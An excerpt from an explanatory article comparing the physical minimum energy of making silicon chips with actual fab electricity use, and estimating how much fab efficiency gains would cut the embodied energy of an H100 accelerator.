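| Separating quartz into silicon and oxygen | 1.1 |
| Purifying raw silicon from 98.5% | 0.0002 |
| Settling one yes-or-no choice for every atom | 0.002 |
| Actual fab electricity, advanced wafer | 2,000 or more |

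The third row is a generous allowance for the pattern, because a chip's design doesn't specify the position of every atom. The minimums leave out the films, gases and chemicals, but adding these would not explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

Williams, Ayres and Heller attribute the large amount of material that goes into a chip to its "extremely low-entropy, organized structure", meaning that its atoms are arranged in an unusually orderly way. The order itself accounts for only a few thousandths of a kilowatt-hour. Almost all of the energy goes into the methods used to create it. Chemical plants have to process all of the silicon to remove a small amount of impurity, fabs etch away much of the film they deposit, and EUV scanners turn less than a thousandth of their power into useful light.

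Precision also makes processes slow. A machine may add only a few billionths of a metre of material while its pumps, heaters and cooling systems run at full power. Gutowski told MIT News that new manufacturing processes are "huge users of materials and energy". His team's figures were conservative because they left out the energy used to make the materials and run cleanrooms.

Fabs use far more than the physical minimum energy, so enormous savings are physically possible, but engineers may not know how to achieve them. TSMC's 5 nm process cut its electricity per layer by 44% over six years, while each new generation of chips has added more steps. Getting closer to the minimum can also require more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to build. This matters most in a fast-growing economy, where the equipment has little time to save as much energy as it took to build.

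Even if fabs became far more energy-efficient, the energy needed to make a whole accelerator would fall by a much smaller proportion. If the fab electricity for an H100's processor and memory fell tenfold, the payback time for that electricity would drop from about six days to less than one. But the total energy needed to make the H100 and its share of the server would fall by only 15 to 28%, or somewhat more if the server's other chips improved too. Much of the remaining energy would be used to make metals and other materials that factories already produce fairly efficiently.
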